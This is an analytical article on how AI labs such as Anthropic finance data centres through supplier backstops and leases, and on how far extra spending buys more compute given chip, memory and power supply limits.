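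Lake Mariner's debt pays 7.75%, two percentage points more than the A2 tranche of the chip deal, even though Google is a very strong guarantor. One likely reason is that Google's backstop takes effect only when the lease begins, so investors depend on TeraWulf during construction. The backstop also has conditions and limits. Lake Mariner has no comparable tranche without Google's support, so there is no way to estimate how much the backstop lowered the rate.

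The ten-year lease will probably outlast the first chips in the building. The site will then need new chips to remain useful, but the building's lenders have no contract guaranteeing that anyone will buy them. They are relying on Fluidstack, and if necessary Google, to keep paying rent.

### Would this work for much larger projects?

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the binding constraint in the near term, partly because of when these loans were made. Lenders committed much of the money before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, which makes this a stronger test of whether financing is available than a loan to an already large company. By May 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, enough to support much larger leases. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the $34.5 billion deal as the start of a programme to finance more than 20 gigawatts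 for frontier labs through 2028. Epoch expects further deals to become cheaper and larger if the first ones perform well.

However, few companies can provide such backstops. If Broadcom backed 20 gigawatts on the terms of the first deal, its maximum exposure would be roughly $580 billion. That somewhat overstates the risk, because the first deal covers more than a gigawatt and Broadcom's exposure on each deal falls as the tenant pays. But $580 billion is far more than the $345 billion of AI chip revenue that Broadcom projects for its 2027 and 2028 financial years combined, according to figures in TradingPedia's *Broadcom Lines Up $42B in Chip Financing for Anthropic* (2026).

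In a second deal in October, Blackstone and three banks agreed to finance a $63 billion purchase of Broadcom equipment for Anthropic, as reported in UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). If Anthropic defaults and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom pays the difference. Its maximum exposure is about $43 billion, or 68% of the deal, compared with 84% for the first one. Lenders therefore accepted less protection per dollar. They may have become more comfortable with these deals, but Anthropic had also become a much stronger tenant by then, which could explain the change just as well. In dollars, Broadcom's exposure still grew by about half.

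Epoch's conclusion also depends on revenue continuing to grow quickly. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals with stated amounts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the capacity. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, which comes to about $67 billion a year. Revenue would have to grow by about half to match those compute payments, before salaries and other costs. Lenders who have watched revenue multiply may be confident that it will. If growth stalled, they would have far less reason to finance the next project, even if Anthropic could still pay for the current one.

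The third weakness is that Anthropic is a single, unusually successful borrower. CoreWeave's high borrowing costs suggest that investors charge weaker tenants and owners more. Chips also vary as collateral. An analyst at the rating agency KBRA told Fortune that TPUs are harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's chips, because fewer customers can use them. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co described the financing as a concentrated bet on two companies earning enough revenue to support it. The case is good evidence that a leading lab can finance its growth through 2027 or so, but weak evidence that a smaller lab could do the same or that investors would finance spending several times as large.

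### When suppliers fund their own customers

Under a March 2026 agreement, Anthropic can also borrow up to $42 billion from Broadcom for eligible lease payments by selling it *convertible notes*, loans that can turn into shares. The money could cover about a third of a five-year, $125.2 billion lease of TPU capacity. On an eligible lease, Broadcom could sell the equipment, guarantee some of the debt that paid for it and lend Anthropic part of the rent. The notes normally carry interest of 9% a year, but the rate rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions.

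Such a loan is circular financing, like the suppliers' equity stakes in labs. Suppliers other than Broadcom also finance Anthropic this way. Google could provide $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026).

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab, which spends the money on chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chipmaker gets its cash back as revenue, so its stake in the lab has cost it the $4 billion of production. The lab gets chips it could not otherwise afford, without any money from outside investors. But if other customers would have paid full price for the same chips, the chipmaker has given up $10 billion of sales, and the deal changes who gets the chips without increasing the total. A backstop, by contrast, draws in savings from pension funds, insurers and other outside lenders.

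The International Monetary Fund (IMF) examined 14 publicly disclosed circular transactions since 2023. Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue* (2026) reports that they involved about $300 billion of equity investments, $650 billion of debt and $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. About $320 billion of the debt was associated with the companies that received the investments, including debt guaranteed by the investors. Adding the three totals would count some dollars twice, because a lab may use both the equity and the debt to pay for the promised purchases.

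Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, wants outside investors to provide much more of the money. On 10 August 2026, it announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise over $500 billion from third parties "over time" (press release, Apollo 2026). Special-purpose vehicles would borrow up to tens of billions of dollars at a time, using computing equipment as collateral, and lease the equipment to Nvidia's customers, according to a person quoted in The National's *Nvidia turns to Wall Street giants to raise $500bn for AI infrastructure* (2026). In a blog post about the partnerships, Nvidia argued that investors can now finance AI data centres as productive infrastructure, through standard, repeatable deals instead of negotiating each project from scratch.

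The $500 billion is a target. The agreements are non-binding, and the investment firms will assess each deal separately (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA Rallies $500 Billion Wall Street Alliance To Fuel AI Expansion*). Executives said many deals already in progress would count towards the target, so some of the money would have gone to AI anyway.

Nvidia may support up to 25% of a project, which would come to $125 billion if the partners raised the full $500 billion. That is about as much as the $127 billion of free cash flow Nvidia generated in the year to July, according to figures in Asianet Newsable (2026). Separately, Nvidia had been in talks to backstop as much as $250 billion to help OpenAI lease capacity at a planned data-centre site in Ohio. If Nvidia kept adding backstops on that scale, it would put several years of its cash flow at risk.

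### Does supplier finance speed up investment?

The strongest argument that outside capital speeds up AI development is that chips and buildings have to exist before customers can pay to use them. Anthropic attributes its current revenue partly to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. A lab that paid for everything from past earnings would always be building for the market of a year or two ago. Backstops let lenders provide the money early, and suppliers are well placed to bear the risk because they know the equipment and can look for another customer if the first one fails. Most of the money lenders release to these SPVs goes directly into hardware or construction.

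It is harder to estimate how much sooner Anthropic got its compute. By the end of September 2026, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit lines, about three times the debt financing its chips and buildings, so it could have paid for them itself by then. The leases therefore probably brought this project forward by months, but less than a year. Investors may have put money into Anthropic partly because it had already secured the compute, so this estimate may be too low. A smaller company that could not raise as much equity might have waited years or never built.

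Competition between suppliers could also make credit easier to get. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research, quoted by TradingPedia, thinks Broadcom has to offer financing because Nvidia already supports customers with its own balance sheet. Easier credit lets more companies bid for chips, but it doesn't increase the number of chips that factories can make that year.

### The risk that lenders share

A supplier's backstop protects each lender, but it doesn't remove the risk that the lab can't pay. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, has argued that such guarantees may make individual lenders safer while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. A pension fund might own shares in Broadcom, debt secured on Anthropic's chips and a bond that paid for Anthropic's data centre. All three could lose value if Anthropic's sales fell short of expectations, even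 though they look like different investments.

The IMF calls the suppliers' version of this problem *wrong-way risk*. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom could have to pay out on its backstops just as it was losing money on its convertible notes and losing the customer it expected to be its largest buyer of compute in 2027. Broadcom's guarantees are worth less to lenders because its fortunes are closely tied to Anthropic's.

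Circular deals can also make demand look stronger than it is. When a supplier invests in a lab, the lab's valuation rises, and the lab's purchases then increase the supplier's sales, which may encourage both to raise and spend more money. An essay on interest.co.nz describes this kind of feedback loop between valuations and capital spending. But circular deals don't prove that demand is weak, because a lab can have real paying customers even if a supplier financed the chips that serve them. A better test is whether those customers' payments will eventually cover the rent.

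According to Schroeder (2026), in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*, the Federal Reserve said in its November stability report that large suppliers might absorb losses in a downturn and protect other investors, but that their exposure could also be "substantially larger" than the debts on their balance sheets suggest. Which effect is stronger depends on the size of the losses. Broadcom could probably absorb one failed lease, but an industry-wide fall in demand would test many guarantees at once.

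### Why $3 trillion of obligations is not $3 trillion of debt

Many of these promises are *off-balance-sheet*, meaning that a company's accounts don't list them as debt. Under US accounting rules, for example, a company records a lease on its balance sheet only when the asset becomes available for use, so a signed lease for an unfinished data centre appears only in the notes to the accounts.

The Federal Reserve estimated that Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle together have more than $3 trillion in off-balance-sheet AI obligations. UA.News' *US Federal Reserve finds over $3 trillion in off-balance-sheet AI obligations* divides this into more than $1 trillion of leases that have not yet started and more than $2 trillion of guaranteed-payment contracts and *residual value guarantees*, which are promises that equipment will still be worth a certain amount later.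 Some of the contracts are for energy, according to Mint (2026). Federal Reserve governor Barr counted debt separately, although Schroeder describes the $3 trillion as including it. Barr expected the seven companies' debt to exceed $800 billion by the end of the year, Asianet Newsable reported.

One reason the two figures are not comparable is that companies usually report these obligations without *discounting*, which reduces future payments to their value today. A balance sheet shows a bond roughly at the amount borrowed and leaves out future interest. A list of undiscounted lease payments includes every dollar due over the life of the lease. If a company owes $L$ in equal payments over $n$ years, and the interest rate is $r$, the value today is

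$$PV = \frac{L}{n} \times \frac{1-(1+r)^{-n}}{r}$$

Oracle has $288 billion of data-centre leases that have not yet started, with terms of 15 to 19 years. At a 6% interest rate over 17 years, the payments would be worth about $177 billion today if they began at once, and less if they began later. The payments total 2.3 times Oracle's reported borrowings of $125.3 billion, or 1.4 times after discounting.

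Guarantees make the comparison even harder, because Barr's total counts them at the most that companies might have to pay. Broadcom's backstop for the first TPU deal has a maximum cost of $29 billion. If there were a 10% chance that Anthropic would default while the A1 and A2 investors were owed the full $30 billion, and the racks then sold for half that amount, the expected cost would be $1.5 billion. The maximum is useful for judging whether Broadcom could survive the worst case, but it is a poor estimate of what Broadcom will pay. Contracts for electricity or chips also differ from ordinary debt because the company gets something useful for each future payment.

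These obligations still carry risk. According to Protos' *ECB finds $4.5 trillion in hidden AI debt*, the European Central Bank (ECB) calls such commitments "debt-like in economic terms" and counted $4.5 trillion of them at eight companies, almost four times its total for 2025. The eight are the Federal Reserve's seven companies plus Anthropic, whose data-centre commitments of $895.4 billion through 2045 could account for much of the difference between the ECB's total and the Federal Reserve's.

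## How much compute an extra dollar buys

Lenders and investors can supply money faster than factories can make more chips and memory, so part of any extra spending goes into higher prices.

### Why some of the money goes into higher prices

How the money divides depends on *supply elasticity*, the percentage rise in the quantity supplied when the price rises by 1%. Call it $e$, and assume for simplicity that it is the same at every price. Suppliers then produce

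$$Q = A\,p^{e}$$

where $Q$ is the quantity, $p$ is the price and $A$ is a constant that reflects existing factories and technology. Total spending is price times quantity, so $S = pQ = A\,p^{1+e}$. If buyers spend $s$ times as much, the price has to rise by a factor of $s^{1/(1+e)}$. Putting that price back into the first equation gives the change in quantity:

$$\frac{Q_{\text{new}}}{Q_{\text{old}}} = s^{\,e/(1+e)}$$

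If buyers double their spending, $s = 2$ and the results are:

| Supply elasticity | Rise in compute | Rise in price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 15% | 74% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 3 | 68% | 19% |

When spending rises slightly, a fraction $e/(1+e)$ of the increase buys additional compute, where $e$ is the elasticity of supply. At an elasticity of 0.25, spending 1% more buys only 0.2% more compute. The rest of the money goes to suppliers through higher prices for compute they would have sold anyway.

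Supply is more elastic when sellers have more time to respond. Within a week, they can offer only what they have in stock. Within a year, they can run their factories harder or convert production lines, and within five years they can build new factories.

The market for flash memory, which stores data in phones and servers, shows how low elasticity can be over one year. In the third quarter of 2026, makers shipped 14% more of it than a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research figures in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球 NAND 闪存营收环比增 23% 创新高，三星领跑* (2026). Revenue was about five times as high, as UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in Q3 2026* (2026) reported. Prices therefore rose about 4.4-fold, which implies an elasticity of roughly 0.09:

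$$e \approx \frac{\ln 1.14}{\ln 4.4} \approx 0.09$$

This estimate is rough. Makers sold more expensive products during the year, which exaggerates the price rise, and better technology would have raised output somewhat even at the old price.

Compute as a whole has been easier to buy than flash memory, since the computing power of new AI chips has grown faster than the largest companies' capex. Suppliers expected much of that spending and built factories for it. Buyers who spend more than suppliers expected have to compete for output that is mostly sold already, so an extra dollar probably buys less compute than the average dollar.

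### What a gigawatt costs

A typical AI data centre costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Chips and other computer hardware account for $30 billion of this, and the building, cooling, electrical equipment, construction labour and land for the other $14 billion. Cooling also uses power, and if a site needs 1.14 gigawatts in total for each gigawatt of servers, the cost is about $39 billion per gigawatt of total power, close to the $38 billion Epoch gives elsewhere.

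An earlier estimate, in Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*, was $10 billion for the facility and $20 billion for the chips. The recent figure is higher, but newer chips do more work with the same power, so the increase doesn't mean compute has become more expensive. Nvidia claims its Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous generation.

Some cheap parts can delay an entire data centre. Electrical transformers make up about 5% of the cost, and generators and turbines about 6%, according to estimates by the research firm Bernstein in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. If transformers doubled in price, a data centre would cost only about 5% more, so developers would keep ordering them. But paying more would not get data centres built sooner unless transformer factories could raise output.

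A shortage of one part can therefore make the supply of compute much less elastic than most of its inputs. If every data centre needs the parts in fixed proportions, the combined elasticity for small changes is

$$\frac{1}{e} = \sum_i \frac{c_i}{e_i}$$

where $c_i$ is the share of the cost that goes to part $i$. Suppose memory accounts for 10% of the cost and has an elasticity of 0.1, while everything else has an elasticity of 2. The combined elasticity is about 0.7. A doubling of spending would raise compute by only 21%, compared with 59% if memory were as easy to make as everything else. The price of memory would rise more than sixfold, and memory would take up about 40% of all the spending.

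When a component is scarce, designers can use less of it in each chip. Nvidia was reportedly considering eight layers of memory instead of twelve in each stack on its Rubin Ultra chip, according to IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026). Each chip would have a third less memory, but the same supply would be enough for 50% more chips.

### Advanced chips and packaging

The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the processors that Nvidia and other AI companies design. It expected its 2026 sales to grow by 44% in dollars and kept its capital spending budget at $60–64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Goldman Sachs forecasts that TSMC's capital spending will rise to $85 billion in 2027, and UBS forecasts $90 billion.

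TSMC is trying to build and equip about 20 factories at once, when it used to have four or five under construction, as Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* reported. A chip factory, or *fab*, can still take years to start production. A NOWnews summary of TSMC's October investor conference gives these dates:

| Project | Expected start of mass production |
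|---|---|
| New 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Second fab in Arizona | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan | First half of 2028 |
| Second fab in Japan | 2028 |

TSMC can add some capacity faster by converting equipment from its older 5-nanometre process to the 3-nanometre one.

A finished processor also needs *advanced packaging*, which joins it to its memory on a shared base. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company greatly expands this capacity every year but still struggles to meet all the demand. The elasticity formula doesn't apply if a supplier makes customers wait instead of raising prices enough to balance supply and demand, because a buyer who offers more money may only get a later place in the queue.

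### Memory

Memory makers have raised their prices sharply. Their main product is DRAM, a computer's working memory. AI chips use an expensive kind called *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), made of stacked layers of DRAM. DRAM revenue rose from $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (TrendForce, *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25*, 2025) to $192.6 billion a year later (聯合新聞網, *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*, 2026). Most of the increase came from higher prices. The contract price of one common DRAM chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

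TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* (2026) compares the 369% yearly rise in DRAM revenue with a 4% rise in shipments. This makes supply look even less elastic than it was, because the 4% is the increase over only one quarter, as IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026) shows.

In April 2026, Microsoft attributed $25 billion of a planned $190 billion in capex to higher prices for memory and other components, according to Tom's Hardware's *Skyrocketing component prices push Big Tech capex to record $725 billion* (2026). The same equipment would have cost $165 billion at the old prices, so about 13% of the budget bought no extra compute.

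Price rises have since slowed. TrendForce estimates that DRAM contract prices rose by about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third, and expects a rise of 15–20% in the fourth, including HBM. Price caps in long-term contracts, which cover nearly half of purchases, explain part of the slowdown. Makers of phones and PCs also can't pay much more.

New factories will take longer to help. Micron, an American memory maker, expects the first wafers from its new Idaho factory in mid-2027, and Counterpoint expects most major new DRAM factories to start production in 2028. Most new flash capacity may not arrive until 2029 or later. SK hynix, a Korean memory maker, expects the shortage to last through 2030, but it profits when customers believe this and sign long contracts. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School expects new supply to arrive in late 2027 or 2028, and notes that new supply has ended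 every previous memory boom.

### Power, equipment and construction labour

Moody's says AI construction is increasingly limited by available power, transmission lines and the time needed to connect a site. It also lists shortages of turbines, other equipment and labour. Satellite monitoring by the company Kayrros suggests that construction at a meaningful share of projects doesn't match the announced schedule.

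The power problem will grow with the industry. The International Energy Agency projects that data centres worldwide will use about 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, almost twice the 485 they used in 2025. Investors could pay for all the chips they need and still have to wait for power lines that serve several projects and need permits from public authorities.

Shortages extend beyond electrical equipment. Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* (2026) reported tight supplies of fibre-optic cable, undeveloped land and water for cooling chip factories. When Meta raised its spending plan, it cited the rising cost of memory, land, power and skilled workers. If electricians are already busy, higher pay at first mostly draws them away from other projects. It increases the number of electricians only as new workers finish training.

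### How long new capacity takes

*Lead time* is the delay between committing money and having working compute. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI estimated how it grows with the size of a lab's total investment in compute:

| What the lab has to do | Lab's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
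| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory significantly upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new leading-edge chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A lab spending $30 million on compute can use chips that already exist, while one spending $300 billion would need more chips than existing factories could make. Epoch estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time, though it considers four months plausible.

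Labs already faced such delays in 2025. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated, as the AI publication Transformer reported, that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of that year. A training run of $10^{27}$ FLOP would have used about half of them for three months, leaving too few for experiments and customers. Pandey, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that observers were dismissing larger runs before the data centres needed for them had opened.

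Epoch argues that longer lead times should also slow investment. Because returns are uncertain, investors might expand compute tenfold, then wait to see the returns before deciding whether to do so again. Compute can grow 3.2-fold a year if each step takes two years, but only 1.8-fold if each takes four. On this reasoning, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2035 instead of 2030.

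So far, spending has not slowed in this way. Capex at the four largest companies was 84% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Companies have signed contracts for new data centres without waiting for the previous ones to prove profitable. Investors may become more cautious later, but for now construction is a firmer limit than their need to see results.

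Lead times also give a rough idea of which elasticity applies. If suppliers have only a year to respond, 0.25 is a reasonable guess for compute. This is somewhat higher than the figure for flash memory because designers can substitute other parts and AI buyers can outbid other customers. After two or three years, new data centres and upgraded fabs could raise the elasticity to around 1, and after five years new fabs could raise it to about 3. The later values are especially uncertain because suppliers may choose to build less than prices would justify.

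### How money can loosen the limits

Suppliers may hesitate to build because a new factory could open just as demand falls. Customers can take on some of that risk by promising to buy the output. Micron has signed 26 *take-or-pay* agreements, under which customers pay for an agreed amount of memory whether or not they take it. It estimates that these will cover more than 35% of its revenue through 2030, and customers have backed them with $32 billion of commitments. SanDisk, a flash memory maker, has contracts worth at least $93.9 billion with eight customers, covering about two thirds of its shipments in its 2028 financial year.

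Such contracts increase supply only if they persuade the maker to build more. Otherwise they determine which customers get the existing output. Memory makers hardly need customers' cash to build fabs. Samsung made an operating profit of about $80 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Micron's gross margin was 86.8%. The promise of future sales is probably worth more to them than an upfront payment, but new fabs take time to build even when a supplier is eager to expand.

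Developers can avoid waiting for a slow grid connection by generating power on site. This usually raises the cost of the facility, but electricity is a small part of the cost of compute. Epoch AI puts the full yearly cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at about $8.5 billion, including the purchase cost spread over the life of the equipment. At a grid price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity accounts for roughly $0.6 billion of that. Paying twice as much for power would raise the yearly cost by only 7%, which could be worthwhile if it let the site open months earlier. But turbines are in short supply, so this works better for one developer than for all of them at once.

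The fastest way to get more compute is to pay more than other users. The Korea Times (2026) reported that servers' share of the world's spending on memory would rise from 37% in 2025 to 56% in 2026, while the whole market grew 4.2-fold. Spending on memory would therefore rise more than sixfold for servers and nearly triple for everything else, but at the new prices even the tripled spending buys relatively little memory. In the third quarter, makers shipped about 20% fewer phones and PCs than a year earlier. Even Samsung's own phone and network division lost money, which the company attributed to memory costs.

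Outbidding works best for a buyer with a small share of the market. If a buyer has a share $\theta$ of the output and other users cut their purchases by $h$ per cent when the price rises by 1%, the buyer faces an elasticity of

$$e_{\text{buyer}} = \frac{e + (1-\theta)\,h}{\theta}$$

Suppose the elasticity of total supply is 0.1 and $h$ is 0.3. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how quickly the advantage shrinks:

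| Buyer's share of the market | Elasticity it faces at first | Extra supply it gets by doubling its spending |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7 | 67% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 23% |
| 90% | 0.14 | 9% |

A single lab can therefore buy compute fairly easily even when it is scarce across the industry. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, possibly at a large premium. Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, was already built, so Anthropic did not have to wait for its construction.

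### How long labs can outgrow the world's supply

Frontier labs still have room to get more compute by outbidding other users, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). It estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. Even with xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta included, the share was probably under half. The rest is used by smaller AI companies and for tasks such as choosing which posts and ads to show people.

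These shares are uncertain, especially for Google and Meta, which divide their chips between frontier AI and other work. The world total is uncertain too, because chips often start operating months after they are sold. Depending on the length of that delay, the world had the equivalent of 12–16 million H100s in operation at the end of 2025.

OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's total tripled. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the total and keep growing at those relative rates. After $t$ years, their share is

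$$0.20 \times \left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^t$$

The two labs' share of the world's compute doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% in just under five. If the world's compute grows only 2.5 times a year, the two labs would need all of it after about three and a half years. They would struggle to get more well before then, since the remaining users would be those willing to pay the most to keep their chips. Competition from Google, Meta and other labs would make compute run short even sooner.

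Rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30% by May 2026, even though older chips normally become cheaper to rent as better ones arrive. Epoch considers rising demand from OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause.

Epoch calculates that once the leading labs can no longer increase their share of the industry's compute, growing their own compute fourfold a year would require industry capex to more than double every year, even with better chips. If the industry spent $1 trillion in 2027, it would need to spend over $2 trillion in 2028 and over $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. Without that acceleration, compute could still grow, though more slowly, as companies added new chips to those they already have.

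### Money without chips: Chinese labs

US export controls restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips, high-bandwidth memory and the machines needed to make the most advanced processors. Chinese companies can have plenty of money and still be unable to buy the equipment American labs use. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 10% of the AI compute delivered since 2022, including Chinese-made chips, has ended up in China, compared with 72% in the United States.

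A shortage of one part can limit chip output. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, can't get enough high-bandwidth memory, and many of its 2026 chips depend on stockpiled or smuggled supplies, or on a slower type of memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output will be equivalent to about 23 million H100s, some 26 times as much.

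China's memory supply can also grow with time, but not fast enough to close the gap with Nvidia quickly. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, could go from starting 5,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month at the end of 2028. Even so, if Huawei relied only on Chinese-made memory, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, because Nvidia's supply and chip designs will also improve.

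Epoch also considers a scenario, which it finds implausible, in which Huawei smuggles in ten times as much memory as its domestic supply in 2028. This would cost over $40 billion. Huawei's output would rise about elevenfold but still reach only 11% of Nvidia's. So extra money would buy Huawei much more compute if the memory were for sale, but export controls prevent most such purchases.

A dollar also buys less computing power when Chinese labs spend it on domestic chips. If Huawei's Ascend 950DT costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000, the Nvidia chip does about 3.4 times as many operations per dollar. Per dollar, the two chips move data to and from memory at about the same rate, and for some work that rate matters more. Huawei's software is also less mature. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, tried to train a model on Huawei chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers,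 and went back to Nvidia's chips.

Legal permission to buy Nvidia's chips could change China's compute supply faster than more funding. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more AI compute than it could make itself until at least 2028 or 2029. The paper argues for keeping export controls, but its estimate is consistent with Epoch's finding that China's domestic production is very small.

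Chip scarcity has not stopped Chinese labs from developing AI. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that they have released models that need relatively little compute, and that domestic chips have begun to run popular models and support some training. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese technology company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Labs that can't buy the best chips can still spend money on researchers, better algorithms and less efficient hardware, which partly make up for the missing compute. But Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that Chinese developers will probably still prefer Western chips for training when they can get them.

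## How much faster AI improves with more compute

Extra compute speeds up AI progress only if labs use it for research, and each addition to research compute probably helps less than the one before. How much it helps also depends on whether better algorithms and more researchers can make up for a lack of compute.

### What labs use their compute for

A *final training run* produces the model that a lab releases. Before that run, researchers test ideas on smaller models, generate training data and train models that the lab never releases. They increasingly use *AI agents*, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, such as writing and testing code. The lab also needs compute for *inference*, which means running finished models, mostly for customers.

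Final runs, experiments and research agents all help to produce better models. Serving customers helps only indirectly, by bringing in revenue that can pay for research later. Company filings and press reports give a rough idea of the split:

| Company | R&D's share of compute spending | Final runs' share of R&D compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 74% (2024) | 9.6% (2024) |
| Anthropic | about 60% (2025) | no estimate |
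| MiniMax | about 79% (January–September 2025) | 22.6% (October 2024–September 2025) |
| Z.ai | about 95% (January–June 2025) | 12.3% (July 2024–June 2025) |

The last column uses Denain and Wu's estimates of what it cost to train each company's released models, from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026). The other column is derived from Epoch AI's spending breakdown for Anthropic and the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai, and from its figures for OpenAI. The Anthropic numbers are based on press reports of the company's projections. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

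The share of compute used to serve customers can change quickly. Epoch AI estimates that it was about 40% of OpenAI's compute in 2025, up from roughly a quarter of its compute spending in 2024, though the two estimates use different methods. Tom's Hardware reported that most of Anthropic's compute was still going to R&D when the company filed for its 2026 listing.

The size of a lab's final training runs is a poor guide to how much compute it puts into progress, because those runs are such a small part of R&D. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

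Nobody outside the labs knows how much compute research agents use. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of the company's research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. It doesn't give the starting share, which must have been 1% or less because a share can't exceed 100%.

Labs can also move chips from one research use to another within days. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most advanced model, for security reasons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the training work it analysed, compute used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week, and other models took up about 85% of the freed compute. A lab that gets extra compute is therefore unlikely to leave it unused for long.

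### Research elasticity

*Research elasticity* is the percentage rise in the pace of AI progress when research compute rises by 1%. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses it in a model of competition between labs:

$$\text{pace} = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon}$$

Here $K$ is a lab's total compute, $x$ is the share it uses to make its models more capable, and $\varepsilon$ is the research elasticity. Research productivity, $\phi(F)$, rises with AI capability $F$ because better models help with research.

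Gan sets $\varepsilon$ at one half. Quadrupling research compute then doubles the pace, since $4^{0.5} = 2$, and halving it leaves 71% of the pace, since $0.5^{0.5} \approx 0.71$. This is an assumption of the model, which Gan did not estimate from data. Other values give quite different results:

| Research elasticity | Pace with 4 times the compute | Pace with half the compute | Pace with a tenth of the compute |
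|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.6 times | 79% | 46% |
| 1/2 | 2 times | 71% | 32% |
| 2/3 | 2.5 times | 63% | 22% |
| 1 | 4 times | 50% | 10% |

Slower research can delay AI milestones by less than the drop in pace implies. Gan models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The period lasts 18 months at full speed and 22.1 months if labs halve the share of compute they use for capability research. That is shorter than the roughly 25 months implied by 71% of the pace, because compute in the model doubles every six months and a slower lab has more of it by the time it reaches each stage.

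Estimates of the real elasticity are indirect. One method infers it from how labs divide their budgets. If a lab spends its research money sensibly, an extra dollar should buy as much progress whether it goes to chips or salaries. If chips take 60% of the budget, 1% more chips costs 0.6% of the budget and should add about 0.6% to research effort. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else apart from inference, which implies an elasticity of about 0.6. An estimate for OpenAI puts compute's weight at only a third. An older estimate, that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, would leave up to two thirds for compute.

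A range of one third to two thirds is therefore reasonable, but it depends on labs knowing what their compute is worth to them. The range also measures research effort, and progress may rise less than effort if researchers duplicate each other's work.

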